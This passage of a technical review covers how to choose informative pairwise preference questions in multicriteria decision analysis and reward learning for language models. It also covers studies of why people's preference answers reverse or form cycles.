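It is 1.5 bits in the first case and 0.16 in the second. The same formula works for the other aims if the analyst changes what the probabilities refer to.

| Aim | Measure of uncertainty | It reaches zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best option | Entropy of which option comes first | One option is best under every compatible function |
| Rank all options | Entropy of the winner in each pair, or of each option's rank | All compatible functions agree on the order |
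| Estimate the value function | Variance of the weights | Only one function is left |

Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017), in *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems*, tested rules for finding the best option, some based on the count and some on entropy. For each possible pair, a rule works out how much uncertainty would remain after either answer, then picks the pair that would reduce uncertainty the most. This requires guessing how likely each answer is, and they tried several guesses. For simpler problems they traced the whole tree of questions and answers, and for more complex ones they followed random paths through it. They singled out two rules that did well on average or in the least favourable sequence of answers. The rules helped most when there were many options and few criteria, and when the value curves had few straight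 segments.

The same researchers turned to ranking in *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models* (2017). Their rules use four kinds of information: which preferences are already necessary, the best and worst rank each option can still reach, the share of functions that prefer one option to another, and the share that put an option at each rank. Several rules scored well across a variety of simulated problems. Most tests of selection rules involve no people, but this result also held in an experiment in which 101 people answered pairwise questions to rank ten mobile phone packages on four criteria.

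An older simulation study, *Testing the efficiency of two pairwise comparison methods* (2003), was less encouraging about the savings. A decision maker can find the best of 100 options in 99 comparisons by keeping a running favourite and comparing it with each remaining option in turn. The study measured how many of these comparisons two methods could save, one of them by Korhonen, Wallenius and Zionts, with 50 to 200 options and two to six criteria. Both methods saved less than earlier publications had reported, and the savings shrank very quickly as the number of criteria grew.

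Geometry suggests why the savings shrank as criteria were added. With two criteria, only one weight is free and a single answer can halve its range, but with six criteria, five weights are free and an answer cuts the space of weights along one plane, leaving it as wide as before in other directions. A reward model with thousands of features has far more dimensions than these tests covered, and the savings were already disappearing as the number of criteria grew.

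### Expected information gain

An even split is useful only if the answer reliably shows which half is right. Suppose the analyst has two hypotheses about a person's value function and considers them equally likely. For query A, one hypothesis predicts that the person will choose the first option with a probability of 95%, and the other predicts 5%. For query B, both predict 50%. The analyst expects each answer with a probability of 50% for either query, so the two queries look equally uncertain. Yet an answer to A would make one of the hypotheses 95% likely, whereas an answer to B would leave both at 50%.

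Expected information gain captures the difference:

gain = *H*(answer) − average over hypotheses of *H*(answer, if that hypothesis is true).

The first term is 1 bit for both queries. For query A, each hypothesis by itself leaves little doubt about the answer, with an entropy of

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits,

so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. For query B, each hypothesis leaves 1 bit of doubt, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. A rule based on the first term alone would give both queries the same score. It would also give the highest possible score to a comparison between two copies of the same text.

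The analyst can also calculate the same figure from the entropy of their belief about the hypotheses. Before query A, this entropy is 1 bit. After either answer, one hypothesis has a probability of 95% and the entropy is 0.29 bits, a reduction of 0.71 bits. The earlier calculation is more convenient because it uses only predictions of the answer, while this one requires the analyst to update the probabilities of the hypotheses for every answer to every candidate query. With a large value function and thousands of candidates, these updates can take too much computation for a rule to be usable.

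### Minimax regret

Another family of rules asks how badly a recommendation could turn out. If *U*(*x*; *w*) is the value of option *x* under weight *w*, the maximum regret of recommending option *a* is

*MR*(*a*) = the largest value of *U*(*b*; *w*) − *U*(*a*; *w*) over all options *b* and all *w* still possible.

The analyst recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, and chooses the next question to make that regret as small as possible if the worse answer comes back. Suppose only (7, 5) and (4, 8) are available. As before, (7, 5) could score anywhere from 0.6 points lower than (4, 8) to 0.75 points higher. The decision maker could therefore lose at most 0.6 points if the analyst recommends (7, 5) and at most 0.75 if the analyst recommends (4, 8), so (7, 5) is the safer choice. If 0.6 points are too few to matter, the session can end even if nobody knows which option is better.

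Escamocher and colleagues note that these methods are fast because each answer removes part of the range, but that they share the weakness that a wrong answer permanently excludes values that should have been kept. Bayesian updating avoids this problem but needs a prior distribution and a lot of computing time.

One compromise is to draw many weight vectors at random, count how many of the person's answers would be mistakes under each, and keep the vectors whose count is close to the lowest. The remaining vectors are then used to choose further queries. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time and a wrong vector conflicts with the true one on 20 of the queries asked. On average, the wrong vector will have 16 more mistakes than the true one. Queries on which the two vectors agree don't help separate them, so a useful query is one on which the plausible vectors disagree.

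### Looking several questions ahead

All these rules choose the question that promises most by itself. A question may also be useful because it prepares the ground for a better one. To take this into account, the analyst can define the value of a position with *t* questions left as

*V*ₜ = the largest value, over all pairs, of P(*a* preferred) × *V*ₜ₋₁(after that answer) + P(*b* preferred) × *V*ₜ₋₁(after that answer),

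where *V*₀ is the remaining uncertainty with a minus sign. The formula is simple, but the number of cases explodes. With ten options there are 7,920 possible sequences of two questions and two answers. For eight questions there are about two quadrillion.

Wang and colleagues therefore sample the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. They define the immediate value of a question as the expected fall in the variance of the value function's parameters. Before each question, the software repeats the following steps 300 times:

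1. It follows a path through the questions tried so far, favouring those that have led to large reductions or that it has seldom tried.
2. It adds a new question at the end of the path.
3. It fills up the session with random questions, draws an answer to each from its current predictions, and computes how far the variance would fall.
4. It credits the result to every question on the path.

It then asks the first question with the best average result.

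They compared this policy with six others on 640 simulated cases, each with six to ten options, two to five criteria, and two to eight questions. The tree search left a lower variance than random selection in 588 cases, than the even-split rule in 474, and than a one-step rule that minimises the entropy of pairwise preferences in 466. It also left a lower entropy than the one-step rule in 408 cases, even though that rule is designed to reduce entropy.

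The advantage may not come from looking ahead. When Wang and colleagues extended the entropy rule from one step to two, it did slightly worse on its own measure, leaving more entropy than the one-step version in 350 of the 640 cases. With ten options, 300 repetitions also allow fewer than seven for each possible first question, so the software explores later questions mostly at random. The comparison did not include a one-step version of the variance rule, which would have shown how much the search contributes. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing questions by a rule rather than at random, since the one-step entropy rule left a lower variance than random selection in 544 cases.

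### From ensemble disagreement to information gain

Deep reward learning has used active selection from the start. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, drew many candidate pairs of video clips, and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. When they replaced this rule with random selection to test whether it helped, the system did better on some tasks, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) recall in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*.

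Disagreement only roughly approximates information gain. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, define disagreement as the variance of the predicted choice across the ensemble. Suppose two reward models give the first response a 55% and a 45% chance of being preferred. They predict different choices, so by this definition they disagree as much as two models that predict 95% and 5%. But the information gain is 0.007 bits in the first case and 0.71 bits in the second. Using the variance of the predicted probabilities would fix most of this problem, but a few separately trained networks still only crudely represent the uncertainty that the data leave about the reward.

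To better estimate which reward models are plausible, Zhou and Biyik adapt the extended Kalman filter, an old method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. They treat the network's parameters as the unknown position and each answer as a measurement. A full network has too many parameters for this, so they let the parameters vary in only 200 directions. They can then use the filter to generate a hundred plausible reward models with little computation, and the software computes a comparison's information gain from those models' predictions.

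They tested five ways of representing uncertainty on twelve simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or twirl a pen, with 60 queries per task. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five. Disagreement and plain answer uncertainty each did worse than random selection with at least one. In most tasks, their own method combined with information gain predicted preferences best.

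Two of Zhou and Biyik's results temper this. The advantage in predicting preferences did not carry over when they used the learned rewards to train control policies, where all the active methods performed similarly. Also, nearly all the answers came from a program that chose according to the Bradley–Terry model. When they used labels from a crowd of human raters instead, none of the methods predicted the labels well. They attributed this to differences between the raters.

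### Optimal design

A second line of work borrows from the statistics of experimental design. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, as in a reward model whose last layer is the only part still in training. If *z* is the difference between the features of two responses, and the matrix *V* adds up *z zᵀ* over all pairs asked so far plus a small constant on the diagonal, the novelty of a new pair is

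*zᵀ V*⁻¹ *z*.

A pair's novelty is high when its two options differ in ways that the options in earlier pairs did not. Suppose a pair starts with a novelty of 1. Its novelty falls to 1/2 after the rater answers it once and to 1/3 after the second time, while a pair that differs in an unrelated way stays at 1. D-optimal design picks pairs to shrink the overall uncertainty about the weights, and its greedy form takes the most novel pair each time. G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any single pair.

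Zhao and Jun argue that both criteria waste queries. Suppose that the model puts the score difference for one pair at 3, give or take 2, and for another at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is positive, so the preferred response is already known. The range for the second pair includes zero. They therefore select the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference|,

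which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They also prove that this can save many labels. In their example, each of *d* pairs depends on a separate feature, and all but one have clear winners. The remaining pair's scores differ by a small number *ε*. The number of labels needed grows with *d*/*ε*² for a G-optimal method and with *d* + 1/*ε*² for theirs. With 100 pairs and *ε* = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

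They then selected pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out preferences better than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design started well but stopped improving because it doesn't use the preferences already collected. Uncertainty sampling, which always takes the pair with the smallest estimated difference in reward, started slowly and caught up later. In a second test, the reward models picked the best of eight responses to each prompt. The new rule again did best on average, but the confidence intervals for some of the differences included zero.

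Selecting pairs by uncertainty can also work worse than choosing them at random. Zhao and Jun built an artificial set of 100 pairs, 40 of which were near-ties that differed in much the same way. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40 and neglected the features that decided the others. It left more pairs uncertain than any other method, including random selection.

### Gains over random selection in language models

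Cercola and colleagues apply Bayesian inference only to the last layer of the reward model, which has about 500 parameters. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses. The software draws one plausible reward model at random and selects the response which that model scores highest. It then pairs this response with either another strong response or the one that would make the outcome of the comparison most uncertain. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the mix of these two criteria.

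With 1,400 queries, the best mixture gave a reward model that correctly predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences, against 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 queries, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. The larger gain deserves caution because the random baseline became less accurate despite having more data, and because the reported figures are for the best of five settings. Still, all five settings beat the baseline in both experiments. With 3,500 queries, the best setting always compared two strong responses and ignored uncertainty when choosing the second. This suits how a reward model is used, because training searches for high-scoring responses and errors among poor ones do less harm.

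Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, select a criterion along with the pair. Instead of asking which response is better, a query might ask which is less harmful. The score of a query is

|*q* − *p*| × novelty,

where *q* is the probability with which the language model itself currently favours the first response and *p* is an estimate of how likely a rater is to prefer it on that criterion. If both are 50%, the score is zero, although the answer is as uncertain as it can be. This is the same verdict as in the example of query B, but for another reason: the answer would not be expected to move the language model. Conversely, the score can be high when the answer is almost certain, as long as the language model has yet to learn it. The aim is no longer to find out what people want but to change the system's behaviour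 with as few labels as possible.

They trained three language models with 1,800 labels each. On a dataset with two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, two earlier selection rules did worse than random selection for every model:

| Language model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | Vu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
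| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |

The figures are average rewards on held-out prompts. ActiveDPO relies on novelty and APO on uncertainty in feature space, and neither method accounts for whether a label would correct the language model. On datasets with four and five criteria, the new method still had the highest average reward, but it beat random selection by less than 1% in every case.

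Both studies used other reward models in place of human raters. These models' answers may well be more regular than people's, so the gains could be smaller in practice. Random selection is also harder to beat here than in the multicriteria tests, where it lost about nine times out of ten.

### Informative pairs and answerable pairs

A selection rule can make the rater's work harder. Suppose that two hypotheses about a person put *w* at 0.35 and 0.65. Each of the following pairs flips at *w* = 0.5, so the even-split rule rates them equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model they are far from equal:

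| Pair | Chance of choosing the first option under each hypothesis | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) or (5, 6) | 43% and 57% | 0.02 bits |
| (7, 3) or (3, 7) | 23% and 77% | 0.22 bits |
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5% and 95% | 0.72 bits |

An answer reveals more about the weights when the opposing differences between the options are larger. In the bridge example, the most informative question would compare a cheap repair that closes the bridge for a year with a very expensive one that takes a day. Such a question is also the hardest to answer, because the person has to weigh a huge gain against a huge loss and may never have faced such a choice.

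The Bradley–Terry model leaves this difficulty out. It makes the chance of a mistake depend only on the difference in total value, so it predicts few mistakes on the extreme pair. If the trade-off instead confuses people enough that they choose wrongly 30% of the time, the gain from the extreme pair drops to 0.12 bits, and the moderate pair becomes the better question. The 30% is invented, but the problem does not depend on the exact figure. A selection rule that uses the wrong error model will favor the questions on which that model is most wrong.

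Information gain penalizes one kind of hard question, the near-tie. Its second term subtracts the uncertainty about the person's answer that would remain even if the value function were known, which is high when two options are almost equally good. Zhou and Biyik take their version from a 2020 robotics paper, *Asking Easy Questions*. But an easy question provides no information if every hypothesis about the value function predicts the same answer with the same probability, say 95%. The best question is one that the person would find easy under each hypothesis, but that different hypotheses predict they would answer differently.

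Zhao and Jun, by contrast, consider near-ties the most informative pairs because they want to predict every pair correctly. If the true score difference is 0.1, raters choose the better response only 52.5% of the time, so establishing the order with 95% confidence would take roughly a thousand independent answers about that pair. A rater who sees the pair again may remember the first answer, so the answers would have to come from many people or from related pairs. The order also probably doesn't matter much when the responses are almost equally good.

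Comparing two options of nearly equal value is more informative if the person can answer "about equal." *Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* combines this third answer with rules for choosing pairs, because people may be unable to judge accurately between options of very similar value. Take (7, 5) and (4, 8) again, with *w* between 0.4 and 0.625. An error-free answer yields 0.99 bits if the person must choose one of the two, and 1.53 bits if they may also answer "about equal" whenever the values differ by less than 0.3.

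The third answer also changes which pairs are worth asking about. The values of (6, 5) and (5, 6) never differ by more than 0.25 within that range of *w*, so the person would always answer "about equal" and the analyst would learn nothing. An analyst who knows the indifference threshold therefore avoids pairs with very small differences, just as under the Bradley–Terry model.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed ties. They trained the reward model to predict even odds for tied pairs and dropped the pairs that raters called incomparable. Dropping those pairs keeps guesses out of the data, but it may also remove the comparisons in which each option is much better than the other on a different quality. Those comparisons are the most informative about how people trade one quality against another.

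Asking about one criterion at a time can avoid the conflict. A rater may struggle to say whether a helpful but risky response is better than a safe but useless one, but easily say which is more helpful and which is safer. On the two-criterion dataset, more than half of the pairs selected by Vu and colleagues' method were ones where each response was better on one criterion. When they excluded pairs with conflicting criteria, the average reward fell for all three language models on all three datasets. However, raters who judge each criterion separately never say how much safety they would give up for more helpfulness. Vu and colleagues gave all criteria equal weight, so the developers set the trade-off that raters' answers to the harder question would have revealed.

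### Batches, large pools and a changing policy

The bridge engineer answers one question, and the software uses the answer to choose the next. AI developers instead send queries in batches, because retraining after each answer would leave the raters waiting. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50, Cercola and colleagues updated their models every 200 queries, and Vu and colleagues requested 300 labels at a time. A rule that takes the 300 highest-scoring pairs will select many nearly identical comparisons, because similar pairs have similar scores.

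Novelty handles this well because it depends on a pair's features, not on the rater's answer. The software can pick one pair, lower the scores of similar pairs, and repeat until the batch is full, before any rater sees a question. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose whole batches this way so that raters can work in parallel. Looking ahead loses most of its purpose in a batch, since no answer arrives in time to influence later questions. It would also take a lot of computation, and it brought little or no clear benefit even with ten options.

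The candidate pool is too large for some of the older methods. Vu and colleagues generated 3,000 candidate pairs per round. Wang and colleagues' method takes up to a second to update its value function after an answer, which is quick for 45 pairs. At that speed, choosing one question by trying both possible answers to each of 3,000 pairs could take more than an hour and a half. Information gain remains feasible because the software can compute it from the predictions of a fixed sample of reward models. The even-split rule would also be fast enough, but in a pool this large it would probably find many pairs that divide the plausible reward models almost equally, and it would give no basis for choosing among them.

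A multicriteria analyst can also stop asking about an option once it cannot be the best under any compatible value function. Reward learning has no fixed list of options to narrow in this way, because the language model changes during training and keeps writing new responses. Vu and colleagues therefore generate new pairs in every round. The pairs that were most informative about an early version of the model may concern mistakes it no longer makes, and the current version may write in a style that no rater has compared with anything. Minimax regret has the same problem, because its guarantee covers only a known set of options.

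Finally, developers can only ask raters to compare behaviour that the system produces. If a language model never writes a blunt refusal, raters can't say whether they would prefer one. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe the same obstacle for robots and other agents, which have to reach a situation before anyone can judge their behaviour in it. Finding the most informative behaviour to compare is computationally intractable in general, so they draw a plausible reward function at random and train the agent to do well by it. Different draws lead to different behaviour, so raters see things that the agent would not have done if trained on the current best guess of the reward function.

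## Why one person's answers contradict each other

Every rule for choosing the next question assumes that the answers come from a single value function, perhaps with some noise. But people often give inconsistent answers, which conflict with one another in ways that no value function allows. They may reverse themselves, preferring plan A to plan B and then B to A, or go round in a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

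Suppose the bridge engineer chooses plan A on Monday and plan B on Tuesday. The engineer may have misread a figure on one of those days. Plan B may have become the working plan overnight, so that going back to A now feels like losing thirty days. The engineer may have found out on Monday evening that the detour runs past a hospital. Or the engineer may have had no view on how to weigh money against closure, and picked a plan only because the software required an answer.

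All four cases leave the same record, one answer for A and one for B, but an analyst should treat them differently. Random slips cancel out if the analyst asks often enough. But the engineer's opinion changed after hearing about the hospital, so averaging the answers from before and after would give an opinion the engineer never held.

### Reversals among 72 students

Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, had 72 management students in Helsinki make two decisions on a computer. The students first chose one of 33 washing machines by price, washing time and electricity use. They then chose one of 43 homes by price, location, floor area, number of rooms and condition. The homes came from newspaper advertisements. Many of the students were looking for a flat, and the researchers promised them more details about the home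 they picked.

The students typed in the values they wanted, and the software displayed a row of options leading from their current choice toward those values. The option they liked best became the starting point for the next round. They could return to an earlier option or finish at any time. On average they took 1.9 rounds to choose a washing machine and 2.3 to choose a home.

Even in such short sessions, 32% of the students contradicted themselves at least once over the washing machines, and 18% over the homes. One student was shown a row of seven machines and picked one that cost $473, took 65 minutes and used 1.6 kilowatt-hours. In the next round, the student switched to another machine from that first row, which cost $395, took 76 minutes and used 1.5 kilowatt-hours. In nearly all the contradictions, a student likewise chose something they had earlier passed over. Two of the researchers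 suspected that the students had not taken the task seriously, but when they tried the software, they contradicted themselves too.

Only six students reversed themselves in both problems. Chance alone would produce about four if reversing in one problem were unrelated to reversing in the other, so there is little sign that some people are especially prone to it. An analyst therefore can't prevent reversals by screening people beforehand. The 18% may also understate the problem, because anyone who stops after one round has no opportunity to reverse. For the homes, 45 students completed enough rounds for the researchers to test their answers further. If only those students could have reversed, the rate was 13 in 45, or 29%.

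### Gains and losses from a moving reference point

Korhonen and colleagues explain the reversals with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s. According to this theory, people judge an option by how much they would gain or lose compared with some reference outcome, and losses weigh more than equal gains.

Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe an experiment that shows the effect. People chose between job X, with limited social contact and a 20-minute commute, and job Y, with moderate social contact and a 60-minute commute. Among those asked to imagine that their current job was isolated and 10 minutes away, 70% chose X. Among those asked to imagine a very sociable job with an 80-minute commute, only 33% chose X. Both offers meant a longer commute than the isolated job, especially Y,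 and less social contact than the sociable job, especially X.

In an interactive method, the reference point can change every round because people naturally compare the other options with the one they just picked. For example, say two options score (1, 2) and (2, 1) on two criteria, where higher is better. Someone who holds the first would gain a point on one criterion and lose a point on the other by switching. If they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, they will keep the first option, but they would have kept the second had they started with it. Their preference reverses depending on where they start, even though neither answer is a mistake.

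Korhonen and colleagues also construct a full preference cycle from three options, which score A (0, 1.5), B (1.1, 0.5) and C (0.6, 1.0) on two criteria. Differences on the first criterion count at face value, and differences on the second count as their square roots. Losses on either criterion count 1.075 times as much as gains.

| Move | First criterion | Second criterion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
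| A to B | +1.1 | −1.075 × √1.0 = −1.075 | +0.025 |
| B to C | −1.075 × 0.5 = −0.538 | +√0.5 = +0.707 | +0.170 |
| C to A | −1.075 × 0.6 = −0.645 | +√0.5 = +0.707 | +0.062 |

Each move looks like an improvement, so the person goes from A to B to C and back to A.

This cycle comes from the square root, which gives small differences an outsized effect, rather than from loss aversion. Giving up a whole point on the second criterion at once counts as a loss of 1, but regaining it in two halves counts as a gain of 0.71 each time, or 1.41 in total. If value were linear in both criteria, loss aversion could never produce such a cycle, because over a full lap the gains on each criterion equal the losses, and losses count at least as much as gains. Loss aversion actually discourages the moves. If losses counted the same as gains, the three moves would be even more attractive, with net values of 0.10,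 0.21 and 0.11, and if losses counted more than 1.1 times as much, the person would stay at A. This reluctance to move may also be why the students stopped so soon.

The researchers then checked whether prospect theory fitted the students' choices of a home. They gave each criterion one weight for gains and another, at least as large, for losses. Software found weights that agreed with the answers of 39 of the 45 students, but the answers of 19 of those 39 also fitted a weighted sum without loss aversion. The five criteria also gave the model ten weights to adjust to answers from only a few rounds, which makes a fit easier to find.

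A more serious weakness is that the test compared the option a student picked only with the one the student held at the time, and left out the student's preference for it over the other options in the row. Korhonen and colleagues did this on purpose, because the theory is about comparisons with a reference. As a result, the test cannot detect a reversal like the one over the washing machines, since it leaves out the student's first rejection of the $395 machine. The experiment is good evidence that willing people reverse themselves within two rounds, but much weaker evidence that loss aversion is the reason.

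### Are the cycles only noise?

People who never change their minds can still produce cycles by making mistakes. To find out how many, one has to ask the same question twice. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, gives an example in which 100 people answer a question twice and 20 of them change their answer. If everyone errs with probability *e* each time, a change means exactly one error, so

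2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.20,

and *e* is about 0.113. If 75% chose the first option in each round, the share who truly prefer it is then 82%.

The same error rate also predicts cycles. Someone who ranks three options X, Y, Z in that order will appear to cycle after a slip on X against Z alone, or after slips on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The chance is

*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*),

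half the rate at which answers change. With 20% changed answers, one should expect about 10% cycles from people whose preferences contain none.

One person's answers can contradict each other even when none of them is a mistake. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who meets his adviser every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and each time lets her choose between two places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building each day. Her preferences therefore have a consistent order on any given day, although her choices seem to form a cycle when the days are combined.

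Such a mixture of orders still has to obey a limit. If the adviser is nearer to A than to B on 90% of days, and nearer to B than to C on 90% of days, then C can be nearer than A on at most 20% of days. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested limits of this sort on 107 sets of choices by groups of people in earlier experiments, many of which had reported cycles. Twelve sets fell outside the limits, only four of them by a statistically significant margin. At the usual 5% level, 107 tests would normally produce about five false alarms. They also object to measuring irrationality by counting cycles, because one odd choice can create many. Someone who orders 102 options perfectly, except for preferring the worst to the best, produces 100 cycles.

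Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, replied with lotteries designed to elicit cycles. They gave 100 students choices between lotteries in groups of three, and later asked all the questions again. Each student played out one of their choices for real money. In one group, option A was an equal chance of £15, £15 or £3, option B was a certain £10, and option C was an equal chance of £27, £5 or £5. The most common pattern was to prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. In this group 59% of the answer patterns were cycles. The average over ten such groups was 26.5%, against 6% in a control group of more ordinary lotteries.

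The students gave the same answer twice in 68.1% of cases. If the changed answers were slips, equally likely on every question, the error rate would be about 20%, and the formula above would predict cycles 16% of the time. It would also predict that a student repeats the same cycle in both rounds less than 2% of the time, but this happened in 117 of 1,000 cases (11.7%). Students who changed fewer answers also produced more cycles, an average of 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for those who changed more. Random slips should produce the opposite pattern.

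Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, revisited the data because the original statistics can go wrong when people differ in their true preferences and some questions are harder than others. Birnbaum estimated an error rate for each question and the share of people with each pattern of true preferences. Three of the eleven groups of lotteries still showed convincing cycles, with an estimated 34% to 51% of people having cyclic preferences. The average estimate for that type of cycle across all eleven groups was 18%. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, welcomed the reanalysis as largely consistent with the original results.

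Two other studies found much less. When Birnbaum tested 220 people in 2023, asking each question four times, about 3% of the preferences were cyclic after correction for error. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, looked for people who cycled in two related sets of gambles, as one popular theory predicts, and found one among 136 participants. But Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times as well as choices to separate preference from noise, and concluded that a substantial proportion of the cycles in two datasets were genuine.

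Real cycles therefore exist, but they seem to be common only among options designed to produce them. When answers about other options form a cycle, error is the better first guess. Nobody can say how much of the 32% in Helsinki was error, because the study had no repeated questions from which to estimate it.

### Answers that change as the person learns

The limit that Regenwetter and colleagues tested assumes that a person's mixture of preferences stays the same. Birnbaum and Bahra checked this assumption by giving 51 students the same choices up to 40 times, in two sessions a week apart. They concluded that many, if not most, of the students had changed their true preferences during the study.

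Designers of interactive methods expect a person's answers to change and even want them to, at least in the learning phase, while the person is still exploring. A reversal in that phase may mean the person has discovered something. In the decision phase, little new information comes in and the options are close together, so a reversal is more likely to be a slip or reflect a near-tie. The phases have no sharp border, and a surprising option can send someone back to exploring.

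Most of the Helsinki students learned that no option was best on everything, and either lowered all their wishes or held out for the best value on one criterion. Korhonen and colleagues still doubt that the reversals came from exploration, because two rounds leave little time for it. This argument isn't strong, since a student could explore in the first round and decide in the second. The researchers admit that they had too little data to compare the number of rounds taken by students who reversed and students who didn't.

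Besides learning what is available, people can learn what they want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of psychology on constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In classic experiments, people chose one option but rated another higher, and they judged a treatment differently when they read that it had a 90% survival rate than when they read that it had a 10% death rate. On this view, which the school of multiple criteria decision aiding shares, eliciting preferences partly creates them, so there may be no earlier, truer answer for an analyst to recover.

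Constructed preferences still carry information, because they show which considerations the person finds relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues contrast them with non-attitudes, which are answers people give when they have no opinion but want to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave practically random answers.

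### Options that a person cannot rank

Someone may also have plenty of relevant opinions and still be unable to rank two options, which is different from finding them equally good. If the contractor takes 10,000 euros off the price of plan A, an engineer who thought A and B exactly equal now has a reason to choose A, but one who can't say how much a month of closure matters to the town still can't rank them.

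If the software requires an answer, both engineers will choose each plan about half the time, and their answers will look like noise. When three options are compared in pairs this way, the three forced choices form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Korhonen and colleagues wonder whether the student with the two washing machines was simply indifferent. Butler and Pogrebna's students answered with a slider that started at "No preference", and they had to move it to continue. Regenwetter and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rule out indifference or a lack of preference when people compare complicated gambles, and they warn that doing so can produce artificial cycles.

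An analyst can reduce contradictions by offering "about equal" and "can't compare" as separate answers, as Christiano and colleagues did when they asked people to compare video clips. But some people will pick "can't compare" to avoid a hard question they could have answered with more thought.

### When a changed answer is an improvement

A later answer is probably better if the person has learned a relevant fact since the earlier one. The engineer who hears about the hospital should change the answer, and an analyst who gives Monday's answer the same weight as Tuesday's discards the new information. A change is an error, or at least no improvement, if it results from something the person would agree is irrelevant, such as which plan appeared first on the screen.

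Many changes fall between these cases. Someone who has used a reference point without noticing may not regard it as a mistake. A worker who judges other jobs against their present one, and hates to give up its short commute, is not confused. But if the reference point is a first option that the software picked arbitrarily, a preference that depends on it is hard to defend.

The obvious remedy is to ask the person about the contradiction. Morton and Fasolo recommend showing decision makers their answers so that they can reflect on them. Korhonen and colleagues never told their students about the reversals, so they don't know whether the students would have corrected them. A correction would also have indicated which of the two answers the student stood by.

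People's explanations of their own choices are less reliable than this remedy assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. After comparing two answers on why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant praised the accuracy of the answer they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet. Wu did not ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment provides little evidence about how stable the choices were. But it suggests that an analyst should not show people a recorded answer and ask whether they agree with it. It is safer to show both options again, without the earlier choice, together with any new facts.

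Reflection does not always remove a cycle either. Between the two rounds of questions, Butler and Pogrebna's students ranked all three lotteries in each group, which forced them to put the lotteries in order. The share of cycles was 27.1% before the ranking and 25.8% after it.

Some philosophers and economists would not count every cycle as a mistake. Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that some are rational, because differences between options need not add up linearly. Butler and Pogrebna give the example of a fund manager who will reward the broker whose portfolio does best. Portfolio A yields 4 million with a probability of two thirds and otherwise 1 million. B always yields 3 million. C yields 5 million with a probability of one third and otherwise 2 million. A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A five ninths of the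 time. A broker who chooses between two portfolios at a time and wants the better chance of winning should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices serve a clear goal, but no value function can represent them.

### Raters who judge the same pair twice

Reward learning has little data on these contradictions because developers rarely ask a rater the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used datasets lack repeated items.

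*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains one of the few direct tests of whether people repeat their own preference judgments. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

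These raters judged on their own behalf, about their own questions, so they are more like decision makers than the usual contractors are. Their inconsistency therefore can't come from guessing what somebody else would like. But the sample is small, so the uncertainty on the 68% is at least ten percentage points either way, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same", which was also an option.

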